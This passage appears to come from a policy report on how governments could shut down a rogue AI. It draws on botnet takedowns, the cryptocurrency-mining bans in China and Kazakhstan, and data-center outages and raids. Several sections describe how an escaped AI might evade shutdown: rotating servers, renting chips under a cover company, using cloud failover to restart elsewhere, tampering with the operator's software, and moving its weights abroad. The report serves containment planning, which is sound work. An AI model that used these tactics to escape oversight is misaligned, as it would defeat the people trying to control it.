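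Police have repeated these takedowns partly because the criminals recovered. *Operation ENDGAME cracks down on ransomware* (Securing Industry, 2025) reports that the May 2025 phase targeted new variants and successor groups that had appeared since the 2024 takedowns. In November 2026, police took down another 102 StealC servers, which *International operation dismantles malware networks, exposes 6.4 million stolen credentials* (Otto, 2026) describes as building on the June 2026 seizures. The operators may have rebuilt their network after June, or the police may have missed those servers the first time.

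A network can do great harm with few servers. Gootloader, which the November 2026 action also targeted, had infected at least 25,000 computers and caused about $28.8 million in losses since 2018, according to US officials cited by Otto. It ran on 14 servers, all of which Politie's *Internationale actie maakt netwerken van cybercriminelen onschadelijk* (2026) places in the Netherlands. Dutch police had jurisdiction over the machines all along, but they say Gootloader eluded them for a long time because its methods were complex and kept changing.

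### Seizing domain names

Researchers have measured how much takedowns reduce attacks by booters, attack-for-hire services that charge a few dollars to flood a website or home connection with traffic. This is a more direct measure of crime prevented than the number of servers seized. The FBI took down 15 booter websites in December 2018. *DDoS Hide & Seek* (Kopp, Santanna and colleagues, 2019) reports that attack traffic fell only temporarily and that one booter quickly resumed business under a new domain. The researchers studied five months of traffic at a major internet exchange and two internet providers, and also used booters to attack their own equipment.

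*Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu, Kristoff and colleagues, 2025) examines a larger campaign by American, British and Dutch police. On 14 December 2022 the FBI seized 49 domains belonging to 48 booters, about half of those then operating. In May 2023 it seized another 13, belonging to 11 booters. The researchers checked booter sites every week, recorded visits to the seized domains, and combined these data with three independent datasets containing about 47 million attack records.

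After the December seizures, 25 of the 48 booters returned, half of them within 19 hours. All 11 booters seized in May returned, after a median of 42 hours. The reopened sites from the first wave attracted 80–90% fewer visits than the old ones. Attacks worldwide fell by 20–40% after the December seizures but still recovered within about six weeks. The two largest booters had escaped both waves, and new small ones opened. The May seizures had little measurable effect.

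Vu and colleagues estimated the effect with a regression on weekly attack counts. The model represents the logarithm of the expected count as a sum of terms for the long-term trend, the season and the takedown, so a takedown coefficient of *b* multiplies the expected count by *e^b*. In one dataset, from decoy servers that record attacks, *b* was −0.50. Since *e*^−0.50 is about 0.61, attacks were 39% below the expected level. The 95% confidence interval for *b* ran from −0.97 to −0.03, corresponding to a drop of between 3% and 62%. Data from the security company NETSCOUT showed a 16% drop in the type of attack that booters most often use. The takedown may have caused less of the decline than these figures suggest, because attacks also fell around Christmas 2021, without a takedown, in two of the study's four datasets.

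The operators also learned from the first wave. After the second seizure, half of the nine booters hit twice were back online within an hour of registering a replacement domain. The share of seized domains registered in the United States fell from 88% in the first wave to 69% in the second, as some operators moved to registrars that were harder for American police to reach.

### Why lost servers are easy to replace

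Noroozian and colleagues had unusually detailed evidence about the supply of criminal servers. In May 2018, Dutch and Thai police closed MaxiDed, a large bulletproof host, after wiretapping one of its main servers for more than two years. The researchers analysed seven years of its seized business records and checked them against the wiretap data, archived copies of its online shop and some of its payment data.

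MaxiDed ran a marketplace where 14 merchants resold servers from 394 legitimate hosting companies, and it had no network of its own. It listed the kinds of abuse each merchant would tolerate. Fifteen of the companies supplied half of the abuse-tolerant servers sold, but the merchants could have switched to any of the hundreds of others. Supply also far exceeded demand, with customers buying only about 20% of the abuse-tolerant packages on offer. These servers were cheap, at a median of $146 a month for a dedicated server, compared with $95 for one that did not allow abuse.

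The hosting companies shut down some abusive servers before the lease ran out, but no more than 23% in any risk category. Customers with the riskiest plans typically rented for 31 days at a time and treated the servers as disposable. When they lost one early, they typically lost six days of rent. Blacklists helped little. Of the four with data for 2016, the most effective flagged 85 of the 985 internet addresses that MaxiDed's customers were using.

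The study found few good ways to cut off the supply. Two merchants offered 89% of the abuse-tolerant packages, but outsiders could not identify them. The remaining options were to close the marketplace, MaxiDed, or to raise its costs. Raising costs might have worked, because MaxiDed made only about $280,000 in seven years, before paying for staff and offices.

### Arrests and sanctions

Arrests and the fear of them can keep criminal services offline when seizures alone do not. In the December 2022 action against booters, police arrested six people in the United States and one in Britain, and 23 of the 48 booters never came back. One operator told customers the business had become too risky because more police action was coming. A warrant has much less effect when the suspect lives in a country that will not extradite them, which limits the value of the 20 warrants from May 2025.

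Governments can act against hosts in such countries by imposing sanctions that forbid companies elsewhere to do business with them. The United States, Britain and Australia sanctioned Zservers in February 2025, just before Dutch police seized its machines. But a sanctioned host can operate under another name. The United States sanctioned the Russian host Aeza in July 2025, and Aeza then moved some of its internet addresses to a British company called Hypercore. The US Treasury sanctioned Hypercore in November.

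### Would a rogue AI recover as a botnet does?

The main cases differ widely in how long the authorities needed and how long the effect lasted:

| Target | Investigation | Countries | Seized or taken over | Immediate effect | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| McColo, 2008 | 4 months | 1 | Nothing | Spam fell about 60% | 4 months |
| MaxiDed, 2018 | More than 2 years | 2 | Main business servers | Marketplace closed | Not measured |
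| CyberBunker, 2019 | 5 years | Germany and at least 2 others | About 200 servers | Hosting at the site stopped | Site never reopened |
| Emotet, 2021 | 2 years | 8 | At least 700 servers | Police controlled the botnet | Almost 10 months |
| Booters, 2022 | Not published | 3 | 49 domains | Attacks fell 20–40% | About 6 weeks |
| StealC and Amadey, 2026 | Not published | 8 | 326 servers | Servers went offline | More StealC servers seized after 5 months |

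A pessimist would conclude from these figures that an escaped AI could outlast the police. Investigators needed months or years to prepare, while their targets mostly stayed in place. The riskiest MaxiDed customers planned for a month on each server, but an AI could move every day. It would not need command servers either, because each copy of the AI could act on its own. Capturing one copy would not stop the others, and police could not uninstall them all from one place as they did with Emotet. The threat of prison would not deter an AI, although it might deter any people who helped it.

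Police investigations are slow partly because prosecutors need suspects they can identify and evidence that will stand up in court. A government that only wanted to stop an AI could act without either. The network companies that cut off McColo acted on a journalist's evidence, without waiting for a criminal case.

A large AI model can also run in fewer places than Emotet could, because the strongest models need specialised chips, while almost any office computer can run malware. MaxiDed's merchants could choose among 394 suppliers, but five companies own most of the world's AI computing capacity, and each can check which customers are renting large numbers of chips. The remaining capacity still amounts to millions of chips. A rogue AI that rented only a few hundred, under a plausible company name, might look as ordinary as the criminal servers did among the lawful customers of MaxiDed's suppliers.

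Hijacked home computers would run a large model poorly. If each had 10 gigabytes of usable graphics memory, a one-terabyte model would have to be split across 100 of them, and every word of output would pass through all 100 in turn. At a twentieth of a second per step, each word would take five seconds and a 400-word answer more than half an hour. The network could work on many answers at once, so its total output could still be large, but it would be slow to react and would stall whenever an owner switched off a computer. Gootloader's 25,000 victims could run 250 copies only if each had a suitable graphics card, and few office computers do.

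The botnet comparison is therefore much more worrying for a model small enough to run on one ordinary computer. Such a model could spread and recover much as Emotet did, and police would have no reliable way to find every copy. A large model would be easier to contain, especially before it had spread beyond one or two data centers. Capable models will become harder to contain as developers fit more ability into smaller ones.

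## What happened when states shut down cryptocurrency mining?

In 2021 China shut down most of its cryptocurrency mining industry, then the world's largest, in just over five weeks. Worldwide mining recovered within six months as machines started up in other countries, and a good deal of mining also resumed secretly in China. The ban is the largest known government-ordered shutdown of computing, and so the closest precedent for an order to close AI data centers.

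Like an AI data center, a Bitcoin mine packs specialised chips into one place and uses a great deal of electricity. But its chips only make random guesses, a tiny fraction of which earn new bitcoins. Anyone can estimate the network's hash rate, the number of guesses it makes per second, from the public record of how often a guess succeeds, so outsiders can measure a shutdown without relying on the government that ordered it.

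Each country's share of the total is less certain. Most miners join pools, which combine their members' guesses and share the winnings. Researchers at Cambridge University map mining from the locations that some pools report. Rauchs (2021), in *New data reveals timeline of China’s bitcoin mining exodus*, says that this sample covered about 37% of the network.

### China's orders

On 21 May 2021 a committee of the State Council, China's central government, announced a crackdown on Bitcoin mining. The aims were to protect the financial system and meet targets for clean energy and carbon emissions, according to the South China Morning Post's *China to crack down on mining of cryptocurrencies*.

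The announcement alone had little effect. Ethereum, another cryptocurrency, was then mined largely on graphics chips, which are closer to AI chips than Bitcoin machines are. The Block's *Ethereum's hash rate sinks 20% after China's mining shutdown orders* reports that Ethereum's hash rate held fairly steady for two weeks and began to fall sharply only after 9 June, when Xinjiang told officials in one industrial zone to cut power to mines. Companies there had until 2 p.m. that day to stop, according to the news site Forkast. One large Chinese pool lost 35.9% of its Bitcoin hash rate in one day that week.

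On Friday 18 June, Sichuan, the second-largest mining province, ordered the state grid company to close 26 companies by Sunday, according to a notice that the South China Morning Post verified. Electricity suppliers also had to investigate their other customers, cut off any miners immediately and report back within a week. China Services Info's *Sichuan targets virtual currency mining* reports that the mines lost power early on Sunday, less than two days after the order. The translated order in CoinDesk's *Sichuan becomes latest Chinese province to order bitcoin miner shutdown* shows that the grid company had already inspected the 26 companies and reported them as suspected mines, which is partly why it could move this fast.

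Several news outlets reported that Yunnan had banned mining outright, then retracted the story because the notice they had relied on appeared to be fake. Fortune (2021) explains that the province had instead ordered a clean-up of mines that bought electricity directly from power stations. Those mines bypassed the state grid, so the grid company could not simply disconnect them as it had in Sichuan.

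Bitcoin's global hash rate fell 38% in June, roughly China's share before the ban, according to *Geographic shift* (Rauchs, 2021). *The Great Mining Migration* (2021), on DSHR's Blog, reports that China's reported mining fell from 70.9 exahashes per second in May (an exahash is a billion billion guesses) to zero in July. Bitcoin used about 89 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2021, an average of roughly 10 gigawatts, and China's share of mining in May was 44%. China therefore switched off about 4.5 gigawatts of computing, more than five times what the computing equipment at Abilene can draw.

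### Where the machines went

The global hash rate reached its lowest point, 57.47 exahashes per second, on 27 June. This is a single day's estimate and probably exaggerates the fall, since miners' success at guessing is partly luck. By 21 December the rate was 193.64, almost its level before the ban, and in February 2022 it set a record of 248.11, according to the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Bitcoin mining* (2022).

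The US share of mining rose from 16.8% in April 2021 to 35.4% in August, and Kazakhstan's rose from 8.2% to 18.1%. These figures make the migration look bigger than it was, because removing China's 46% of the April total would alone have raised the US share to about 31%. US mining grew from 26.18 exahashes per second in June to 42.74 in August, a gain equal to nearly a quarter of what China had lost. Some of that gain probably came from new equipment rather than machines moved from China, because US mining had been growing quickly before the ban.

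Many machines did move, however. Forkast reports that one company, BitFuFu, shipped 80,000 of them from China to Kazakhstan in 2021. Chinese miners had practice at this, since many moved their machines between provinces every year to follow cheap hydropower. During the 2020 rainy season, Sichuan's share of Chinese mining rose from 14.9% to 61.1%, while Xinjiang's fell from 55.1% to 9.6%, according to Rauchs.

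China also had little reason to stop miners from taking their machines abroad. Miners who left no longer burned Chinese coal or posed much risk to Chinese savers. But a government trying to stop an AI would want to keep the chips where they were, and could guard or confiscate them when it cut the power.

### Mining in hiding

In September 2021, after two months of reporting no mining in China, the pools reported 30.47 exahashes per second there, or 22.29% of the world total. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance doubts that miners could have found or built so many hidden sites in a month. It thinks many had kept mining through the summer and disguised their location by routing their traffic through foreign servers. In August, the pools had placed about 9% of the hash rate in Germany and Ireland, where the researchers know of no significant mining.

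This explanation is probably incomplete. Before the ban, the rest of the world supplied about 90 of the roughly 161 exahashes per second worldwide. The total then fell 38% to about 100, so hidden Chinese mines could have supplied only about 10 at the end of June, unless mining elsewhere had shrunk. If the pools' figures are roughly right, most of the 30 that appeared in September came from miners who stopped in June and restarted over the summer. Either way, about two-fifths of the computing power China reported in May was apparently running there again within three months.

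Covert miners used off-grid electricity and spread their machines across small sites. Forkast reports that investigators looked for unusual power consumption and internet traffic to mining pools, and that China's anti-corruption agency warned of officials using state resources to mine. In September 2021 the central government banned new mining projects and made enforcement part of local governments' energy-saving assessments, according to Xinhua's *China to tighten clampdown on virtual currency mining* (2021).

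Shanghai made ordinary data centers help find cryptocurrency mining, an approach that a government looking for a rogue AI might copy. In *关于签署不参与虚拟货币“挖矿”行为信用承诺书的通知* (2022), the Shanghai Municipal Commission of Economy and Informatization told operators to check their own sites for mining, including by customers, and to sign a pledge not to take part. Operators that broke the pledge would face higher electricity prices and a mark against their official credit record.

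Even so, China still had 14% of the world's Bitcoin mining at the end of October 2025, according to Reuters (2025). A miner in Xinjiang told Reuters that the region has more electricity than it can send elsewhere. A source at a mining-machine maker also attributed the continued mining to local governments that had built more data centers than they could use. China never banned the sale of mining machines, and one manufacturer, Canaan, earned 30.3% of its revenue there in 2024, up from 2.8% in 2022.

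By mid-2026, China's hashrate was about 115 exahashes per second, or 12.2% of the global total, according to *Global Hashrate Heatmap Update* (Philpot, 2026). That hashrate is well above the level before the ban, but the hidden mines probably use less power than the old ones did, because newer machines make far more guesses with the same electricity. Enforcement in Xinjiang has been slowly reducing China's hashrate.

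### Kazakhstan

After China banned cryptocurrency mining, Kazakhstan, which had cheap coal power and empty industrial buildings, became the second-largest mining country. Pulitzer Center's *Bitcoin Mining Was Booming in Kazakhstan. Then It Was Gone* (2023) reports that registered mines were using more than 600 megawatts in 2021. A government minister estimated that unregistered mines, usually hidden inside other businesses, used more than a gigawatt at their peak. National electricity use rose 8% between January and October, four times the usual rate, and parts of the country had power cuts.

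Kazakhstan's government first gave the grid operator, KEGOC, legal authority to limit miners' electricity during shortages, according to BNN Bloomberg (2021). Xive, a company that hosted other people's mining machines, lost power about half the time, then 80% of the time, and after a few weeks lost it entirely.

On 5 January 2022, during mass protests, Kazakhstan's authorities shut down the internet. Within hours, about 12% of the world's Bitcoin computing power went offline, according to Fortune (2022), because a mine cannot take part in the Bitcoin network without a connection. The Internet Society's *Kazakhstan cuts off Internet access* reports that the outage lasted, with brief breaks, until 10 January. It disrupted banks and mobile payments and cost the economy more than $400 million by one estimate. An AI data center cut off in this way could keep working on data it already held.

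KEGOC then cut off grid power to all miners on 24 January. Bloomberg's *Kazakhstan Unplugged Bitcoin Miners Before Blackout Hit Region* (2022) reports that a blackout hit Kazakhstan and two neighbouring countries the next day, after a major power line disconnected. Cutting off the miners had therefore not been enough to protect the grid. The cut-off was supposed to last a week, but most miners never got their supply back.

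The hidden mines took longer to close. In February inspectors disconnected 13 that together drew 202 megawatts, according to Forkast's *Kazakhstan busts illegal Bitcoin mining*. In March the government announced that another 106 had closed, 51 of them by force. CoinDesk's *Kazakhstan Crackdown Forces 106 More Crypto Mines to Close* (2022) reports that the former president's brother and the chairman of a power company were among those involved in mining. The authorities also confiscated equipment worth about $194 million, according to The Block's *Kazakhstan has confiscated nearly $200 million in mining equipment from unregistered miners* (2022).

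The 13 hidden mines drew an average of 15.5 megawatts each, enough for a small town, in a country that was short of electricity. Detecting the mines was probably not the main obstacle to shutting them down. An activist told the Pulitzer Center's reporter that consumption data showed one metals plant using at least three times as much electricity as it should have, though the company denied having a mine. Officials acted against well-connected owners only after the protests had weakened the former president's allies.

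Mining companies found it harder to leave Kazakhstan than to move in. One company drove its machines to Siberia after a friend in the government warned of a wider crackdown, but its co-founder told the Pulitzer Center that many colleagues had lost theirs at customs. Others left equipment to rust. The price of bitcoin also fell by more than half during 2022, which made shipping old machines less worthwhile.

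| Estimated hash rate, exahashes per second | August 2021 | January 2022 | Mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 0 | 40 | 115 |
| United States | 43 | 71 | 345 |
| Kazakhstan | 22 | 25 | 15 |
| World | 121 | 188 | 940 |

The 2021 and 2022 figures are based on Cambridge's data, and the 2026 figures are Philpot's. Kazakhstan's figure for January 2022 was only 9% below its October 2021 peak, but the later decline was large, especially since the rest of the network grew more than fivefold.

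### Kosovo and Venezuela

In Kosovo, the government had less control over the territory where cryptocurrency was mined. Mining grew in Serb areas in the north, where people did not pay for electricity because they did not recognise the government in Pristina. The government banned mining and seized machines, which increased tensions between the communities, according to the Pulitzer Center.

Venezuela reaffirmed a total ban on mining in May 2026, yet its hash rate rose from about 5 to 6 exahashes per second between March and June. Philpot attributes the rise to the state, which runs most of the country's mining and enforces the ban against private miners on the residential grid. A government could similarly order companies to stop using a dangerous kind of AI while it continues to use that AI in its own data centers.

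### How far AI data centers would follow the same pattern

A determined state could probably issue orders to AI data centers as quickly as Sichuan did to its mines, and it would have fewer, larger sites to deal with. Kazakhstan's largest mine used 150 megawatts, less than a fifth of what Abilene's computing equipment can draw. But cutting the power would be less effective. An executive quoted by Philpot says mines can "power down in an instant", and an outage costs them little except lost earnings, whereas most AI data centers have backup power and customers who depend on them.

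AI hardware would also be slower to move. One Kazakh mine ran 10,500 machines on 35 megawatts, about 3.3 kilowatts each. When it closed, its workers packed the machines into cardboard boxes. Each mining machine works independently and needs little besides electricity and an internet connection. The racks at Abilene each weigh well over a tonne and need liquid cooling, fast links to other racks, and skilled engineers to keep them running. If a country shut down AI data centers on the scale of the Chinese mines, replacing that capacity abroad would probably take much longer than six months.

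The recovery of Bitcoin mining is a guide to how fast an industry can rebuild, but a poor one to how fast a single escaped AI system could resume work. Miners who relocate need to bring their machines, while an AI can send its weights abroad in minutes and start again on any suitable chips it can rent or steal there.

A hidden AI might be harder to find than a hidden mine. At Abilene's rate of about 2 kilowatts per chip, 15.5 megawatts would power more than 7,000 AI chips, far more than a few copies of a model need. Investigators also could not look for traffic to mining pools, because an AI need not contact any known address. But a hidden AI cluster would be harder to equip. Chinese miners could legally buy new machines throughout the ban, while AI chips are subject to export controls and a few companies own most of them. Even so, smugglers have supplied large numbers of chips to China.

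The mining bans also cost the governments that imposed them little money. China's planners thought mining contributed little to the economy and intended to compensate provinces for the lost revenue with new data centers, according to Central Banking's *China abandons cryptocurrencies under the PBoC (this time it's for real)*. A government that closed AI data centers would give up the kind of industry China wanted in place of mining.

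## What else stops working when a shared data center is shut down?

Shutting down a shared data center would stop an AI running in it, along with the websites, payment systems and government services of every other tenant. Some services in other cities and countries would fail too, because they depend on logins or databases in the closed building. In past accidents and police raids, the losses ranged from a few hours without card payments to the permanent destruction of a government's files.

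### Why so many services depend on one place

Cloud companies put many tenants in one building mainly to save money. Few customers keep a whole computer busy all day, so the operator rents them virtual servers that share a physical machine. It also spreads each customer's files over many drives, so that a single drive failure doesn't destroy any data. A technician therefore can't find a tenant's equipment by looking around the hall, and has to trust the operator's software to show which machine is running what. Large AI models are partly an exception, since one copy may fill a whole server or rack.

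Cloud services also rely on one another. Before a program can respond to a customer, it usually has to look up a database's network address, prove that it has permission to use the database, and read the data. Operators often keep the main naming and login records in one region because keeping several copies consistent is hard. After an outage in Northern Virginia, AWS (2021) explained that its monitoring, internal naming, authorisation and part of its control plane all ran on one internal network.

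### What recent outages cost

The same region, us-east-1, failed again on the night of 19 October 2025. According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption*, the cause was a timing error between two copies of a program that updates network addresses. The slower copy replaced a new list of addresses with an old one, and the faster copy then deleted the old list because it was out of date. This left DynamoDB, a database that many other AWS services need, without an address.

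Engineers restored the addresses in under three hours, but customers had trouble starting new virtual servers for much longer. The software that manages AWS's physical machines had lost contact with them, and it became overloaded when it tried to reconnect. AWS had no established procedure for this. By AWS's own timeline, the disruption lasted 14 hours and 32 minutes. ThousandEyes' *AWS Outage Analysis* (2025), based on outside measurements, puts it at more than 15 hours and names Slack and Snapchat among the services affected. The outage tracker Downdetector received more than 17 million reports covering 3,500 organisations, according to *A single point of failure triggered the Amazon outage affecting millions*.

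The disruption extended far beyond Virginia. Some customers could not log in to manage their servers in other regions. For about an hour and a half, many users of Redshift, an AWS data-analysis service, could not run queries anywhere in the world, because Redshift relied on a service in Virginia to look up their user groups.

Unlike in a shutdown, virtual servers that were already running kept running during the outage. But once the management software had lost contact with a physical machine for long enough, it couldn't change the state of the virtual servers there until it reconnected. A customer who wanted to stop a dangerous program that night might have found that the stop command didn't work.

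A power failure at a Google data center in London on 20 October 2026 is closer to what would happen if a government switched off one building. Neiss (2026) explains in *Google Cloud: Steuerungsfehler legte Cloud-Zone lahm* that one of the site's two power feeds was under repair when an underground cable on the other failed. The generators did not start because their controllers detected voltage on the feed under repair but did not register that its circuit breaker was open. The batteries ran out at 7:00 a.m. Power returned 80 minutes later, but many storage systems had to repair themselves after the abrupt stop, and 99.5% of the virtual servers were not working until 1:08 p.m., more than six hours after the batteries ran out.

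The building was one of three availability zones in Google's London region. Work moved from the failed zone overloaded parts of the other two. Revolut, a digital bank, reported problems with card payments and cash withdrawals, according to KSL's *Google Cloud outage in UK eases after impacting digital banks*. It also listed 27 services in Singapore as partially unavailable, according to EconoTimes' *A Power Event Affected 38 Products in Google Cloud's London Region* (2026). Royal Mail also had trouble, but said that its letter and parcel deliveries continued as normal.

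South Korea suffered much longer disruption after a fire on 26 September 2025 at the National Information Resources Service in Daejeon, a data center for government departments. A lithium battery exploded while workers were moving it to the basement (The Independent, *South Korea raises cyber threat alert after datacentre fire cripples government services*, 2025). The fire destroyed 96 systems. Officials switched off the other 551 because the cooling had failed, so most of the disruption began with a deliberate shutdown. The disruption affected the postal service, the 119 emergency call service and public warning systems (Lee, *South Korea's govt data-center fire destroys work files, exposes lack of backup*, 2025). Almost three days later, the government had restored only 73 services (BEST Magazine, *South Korea data centre fire halts 647 government services*). After nearly four weeks, it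 had restored 450 of a revised total of 709 (w.media, *South Korea DC fire*, 2025).

The fire also destroyed 858 terabytes of civil servants' work files on a storage system called G-Drive, which had no backup. Lee says about 750,000 officials lost files, but the interior ministry's figure of nearly 191,000 assigned accounts, reported in *South Korea - fire destroys government's cloud storage system* (2025), is probably more accurate. The other 95 destroyed systems did have backups, according to Tom's Hardware's *South Korean government learns the importance of backups the hard way*. But backups only preserve data, and restoring service also required working machines. Asia Business Daily's *NIRS Daejeon Headquarters* (2025) reports that only 28 of the 647 systems had a standby server ready to take over, and none of the 96 that burned did.

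The best cost estimates come from a Microsoft outage that began on 12 November 2026 and did not involve a power failure. Deutscher (2026), in *Massive Microsoft outage disrupts businesses, government agencies worldwide*, reports that a fault from a network upgrade cut off email in more than 70 countries. US courts delayed cases, and British pharmacists warned of slower prescriptions. Organisations that ran Microsoft's email software on their own servers were unaffected. According to the Chinese financial news site CFi.CN, the consultancy Anderson Economic Group estimated that the outage affected 420 million people and cost about $7 billion, which is roughly $17 per person.

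Insurers expect to pay far less than $7 billion. Howard (2026), in *Insurance Loss Estimates for Microsoft Outage Range From $100M to $700M*, explains that many policies cover such failures only after a waiting period of eight to 12 hours, and that people often found other ways to work. Some of the $7 billion loss is probably work that people did a day or two late.

| Outage | Cause | Duration | Services hit | Data lost | Cost estimate |
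|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWS, October 2025 | Error in address records | 14.5 hours | 3,500 organisations | None reported | Insured losses of $38–581 million (CyberCube) |
| South Korea, September 2025 | Battery fire | Weeks | 709 government services | 858 terabytes | No public figure |
| Google London, October 2026 | Power failure | 6 hours | 38 Google products | None reported | No public figure |
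| Microsoft, November 2026 | Fault in a network upgrade | 38 hours, 18 of them severe | Email in 70+ countries | None reported | About $7 billion; insured losses of $100–700 million |

A government that planned a shutdown could avoid some of this harm by letting operators save data and turn off storage in the right order. But keeping the building closed for days would do more harm than the London accident did. The Gulf strikes physically damaged several data centers at once, which did not happen in any of these outages.

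### When police took other people's servers

American police have several times taken unrelated companies' equipment while searching for a suspect's. On 2 April 2009 the FBI raided Core IP Networks, which rented out data center space in Dallas, while investigating complaints from AT&T and Verizon that internet telephone companies had defrauded them. Miller (2009), in *FBI Seizes Servers at Dallas Data Center*, reports that agents appeared to have taken every server in the facility, which held equipment for about 50 businesses. Core IP's owner said that some of these businesses were telephone companies whose customers lost access to the 911 emergency number.

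Three weeks earlier, the same investigation had led the FBI to another Dallas host, Crydon, whose owner said it served more than 300 customers. Data Center Knowledge wrote that it was unclear why agents had taken everything from data centers with so many tenants. The FBI defended the raids, telling Zetter (2009) that a judge would not have signed the warrant for a civil dispute. The investigation led to charges, and *Nineteen indicted in massive cybercrime conspiracy* (2010) casts doubt on whether Core IP's owner deserved the public sympathy he had received. Even if he was guilty, most of the 50 businesses had only rented space from him.

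Searching servers on site takes longer than carrying them away. In 2004, agents spent several hours trying to inspect a small host's terabytes of data, then decided to take all the servers to a laboratory, according to the host's statement in Boing Boing's *FBI shuts down entire ISP to investigate one customer* (2004).

In June 2011 the FBI took more servers than it needed from a Virginia data center while pursuing sellers of fake antivirus software. One of the sellers apparently used a server from DigitalOne, a host with equipment there. DigitalOne said it had given agents everything they needed to find the right servers. Its chief executive suggested in *Instapaper and Curbed Network are among the sites hit* (2011) that the agents had mistaken a whole enclosure for one server, and DigitalOne had no staff there to correct them. Early reports said entire racks were lost, but the company later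 said agents had taken one enclosure of 16 servers, according to Daring Fireball's *The FBI Confiscated an Instapaper Server in an Unrelated Raid* (2011).

That was enough to knock out the sites of more than 100 companies, according to the Los Angeles Times' *FBI raid of DigitalOne Web hosting firm knocks out sites* (2011). If both figures are right, each server had at least six companies on it. One of the affected sites, the bookmarking service Pinboard, was offline for several hours and ran with reduced features for about four days, according to its *FAQ About The Recent FBI Raid* (2011). Pinboard lost no bookmarks because it kept a full copy on a second server. The FBI returned the seized server after about a day.

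### What owners can claim in court

Liquid Motors, which managed inventory for car dealers, was one of the businesses that lost servers in the Core IP raid. The company was not a suspect, and it asked a federal court to order the FBI to return its equipment immediately. The court refused (Zetter, 2009, *Company Caught in Texas Data Center Raid Loses Suit Against FBI*). The ruling concerned only a temporary order, so it did not settle whether the company could recover its losses.

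Other American cases suggest that an innocent tenant has limited rights. In *Zurcher v. Stanford Daily* (1978), the Supreme Court held that police with a warrant may search the premises of someone they do not suspect if they have good reason to think evidence is there. Federal rules let owners ask a court to return seized property, but the government can usually keep evidence while it needs it. In 2008 a federal appeals court ruled that the government owed nothing to a wholesaler whose drugs had expired while the government held them as evidence against a pharmacy.

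Owners do better in court when agents break a specific law. In 1993, under a statute that protects unpublished work, a court in Texas awarded about $50,000 to Steve Jackson Games, a publisher whose computers the Secret Service had seized. It also awarded $1,000 each to people whose private messages were on one of the machines.

These cases are only a rough guide, because they involved searches for evidence, while this kind of shutdown would be meant to stop an AI. The nearest wartime precedent also favours the government. In 1952 the US Supreme Court denied compensation to oil companies whose depots in Manila the Army had destroyed to keep them from the Japanese. Cloud contracts usually limit the operator's liability for events outside its control, so most tenants would bear their own losses unless a legislature decided otherwise. Compensation might also make a shutdown easier to order, because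 operators and tenants would have less reason to fight it.

Courts can order a complete shutdown when the host itself is the wrongdoer. At the request of the FTC, the US consumer protection agency, a judge permanently closed the hosting company 3FN and had a receiver sell its servers. The agency had accused 3FN of recruiting criminal customers, an accusation that would not apply to an ordinary cloud company that unknowingly rented chips to a rogue AI.

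### From one account to a whole region

Officials who want to stop an AI in a shared data center have roughly five options. The broader ones generally depend less on the operator's software and do more harm to other people:

| What officials stop | What has to work | Who else loses service | How certain it is to stop the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| One account | Control plane, honest staff, correct identification | Almost nobody | Low if the AI has other accounts or has tampered with the software |
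| One model | The developer's cooperation and software | Every user of that model | High for the developer's own copies, none for stolen ones |
| One cluster | An accurate map of the machines, and technicians on site | Tenants that share those machines | High if the map is right |
| One building | Access to the breakers, batteries and generators | Every tenant, and some services elsewhere | Very high for that building |
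| One region | The same at several buildings | Many tenants, some of them abroad | Very high for that region, none for copies elsewhere |

Stopping a model can hurt more people than closing a small data center, because a popular model may have hundreds of millions of users while the data center may have a few dozen tenants. Suspending an account can also hurt a customer whose stolen password the AI is using.

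An order to shut down a few machines can shut down many more by mistake. In February 2017, an AWS employee tried to remove a few servers from the billing system of S3, the company's storage service, but entered part of the command incorrectly and removed many more. S3 then failed across the region for about four hours, according to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon S3 Service Disruption*. In February 2026, a clean-up program at the internet company Cloudflare treated an empty value as an instruction to remove everything, and withdrew about 1,100 blocks of customers' internet addresses before engineers stopped it (Haranas 2026, *The 10 Biggest Cloud Outages Of 2026*). Officials in a hurry could make similar errors, particularly if the AI had altered their list of machines.

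Shutting down a whole building may not stop an AI, because cloud customers can arrange in advance for their work to restart elsewhere if a building fails. An AI that controls a cloud account could do the same. If police cut the power to one building, the operator's software might restart the AI in another availability zone within minutes. Officials who close a building should therefore also suspend the account, even if they doubt that the suspension will work. Closing the whole region would prevent a restart in another of its zones, but it could destabilise the electricity grid, and the AI might have an account in another region.

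Whether to begin with a narrow measure depends on how likely it is to fail and how much damage the AI would do in the meantime. Let *p* be the probability that the narrow measure fails, *D* the damage the AI does before officials notice the failure, and *B* the cost of closing the building. If the narrow measure itself costs almost nothing, the expected cost of trying it first is *p*(*D* + *B*), while the cost of closing the building immediately is *B*. Closing it immediately is better if

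*D* > *B*(1 − *p*)/*p*.

Haranas cites an estimate by New Relic, which sells monitoring software, that a serious outage costs a business $1.85 million an hour on average. An outage of six hours, as in London, would cost about $11 million. Closing a building with ten badly affected customers for that long would cost about $110 million. If account suspension fails one time in ten, officials should try it before closing the building unless the delay would let the AI do about $1 billion or more of damage. If suspension fails half the time, the threshold falls to $110 million. The calculation assumes that closing the building always works, which is false if the AI has copies elsewhere, and that the losses have a price, which is false if the closure would disable an emergency telephone line.

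Officials can prepare a broad measure while they try a narrow one. For example, technicians could stand by at the breakers while the operator suspended the account, and open them if the chips were still drawing power after ten minutes. This would shorten the delay and reduce *D*. Officials could also use those ten minutes to warn hospitals and emergency services.

The harm from closing a data center also depends on how well its tenants have prepared. Pinboard survived the loss of its main server because it had another, while South Korea's government had standby servers for fewer than one in 20 of its systems. In July 2026, Britain brought AWS, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Oracle under direct supervision as critical suppliers to the financial sector, according to KSL. Supervisors could ask such companies to keep a list of the essential services at each site, so that officials would know the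 likely harm before choosing a measure.

### Does a dedicated AI campus solve the problem?

Officials could close a dedicated AI campus with much less harm to unrelated businesses than a shared one. OpenAI is the only known user of the chips at Abilene, so closing that site should not affect other organizations' payroll or hospital records. If the campus was training a new model, the shutdown would mainly delay the company, which could resume training from its last saved copy.

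Most AI chips are in smaller sites, not the largest campuses, and many of those sites probably share buildings, power or networks with ordinary cloud services. Even a dedicated campus may depend on shared login or storage services elsewhere, or supply services to other sites. Officials would need the operator to tell them about these links.

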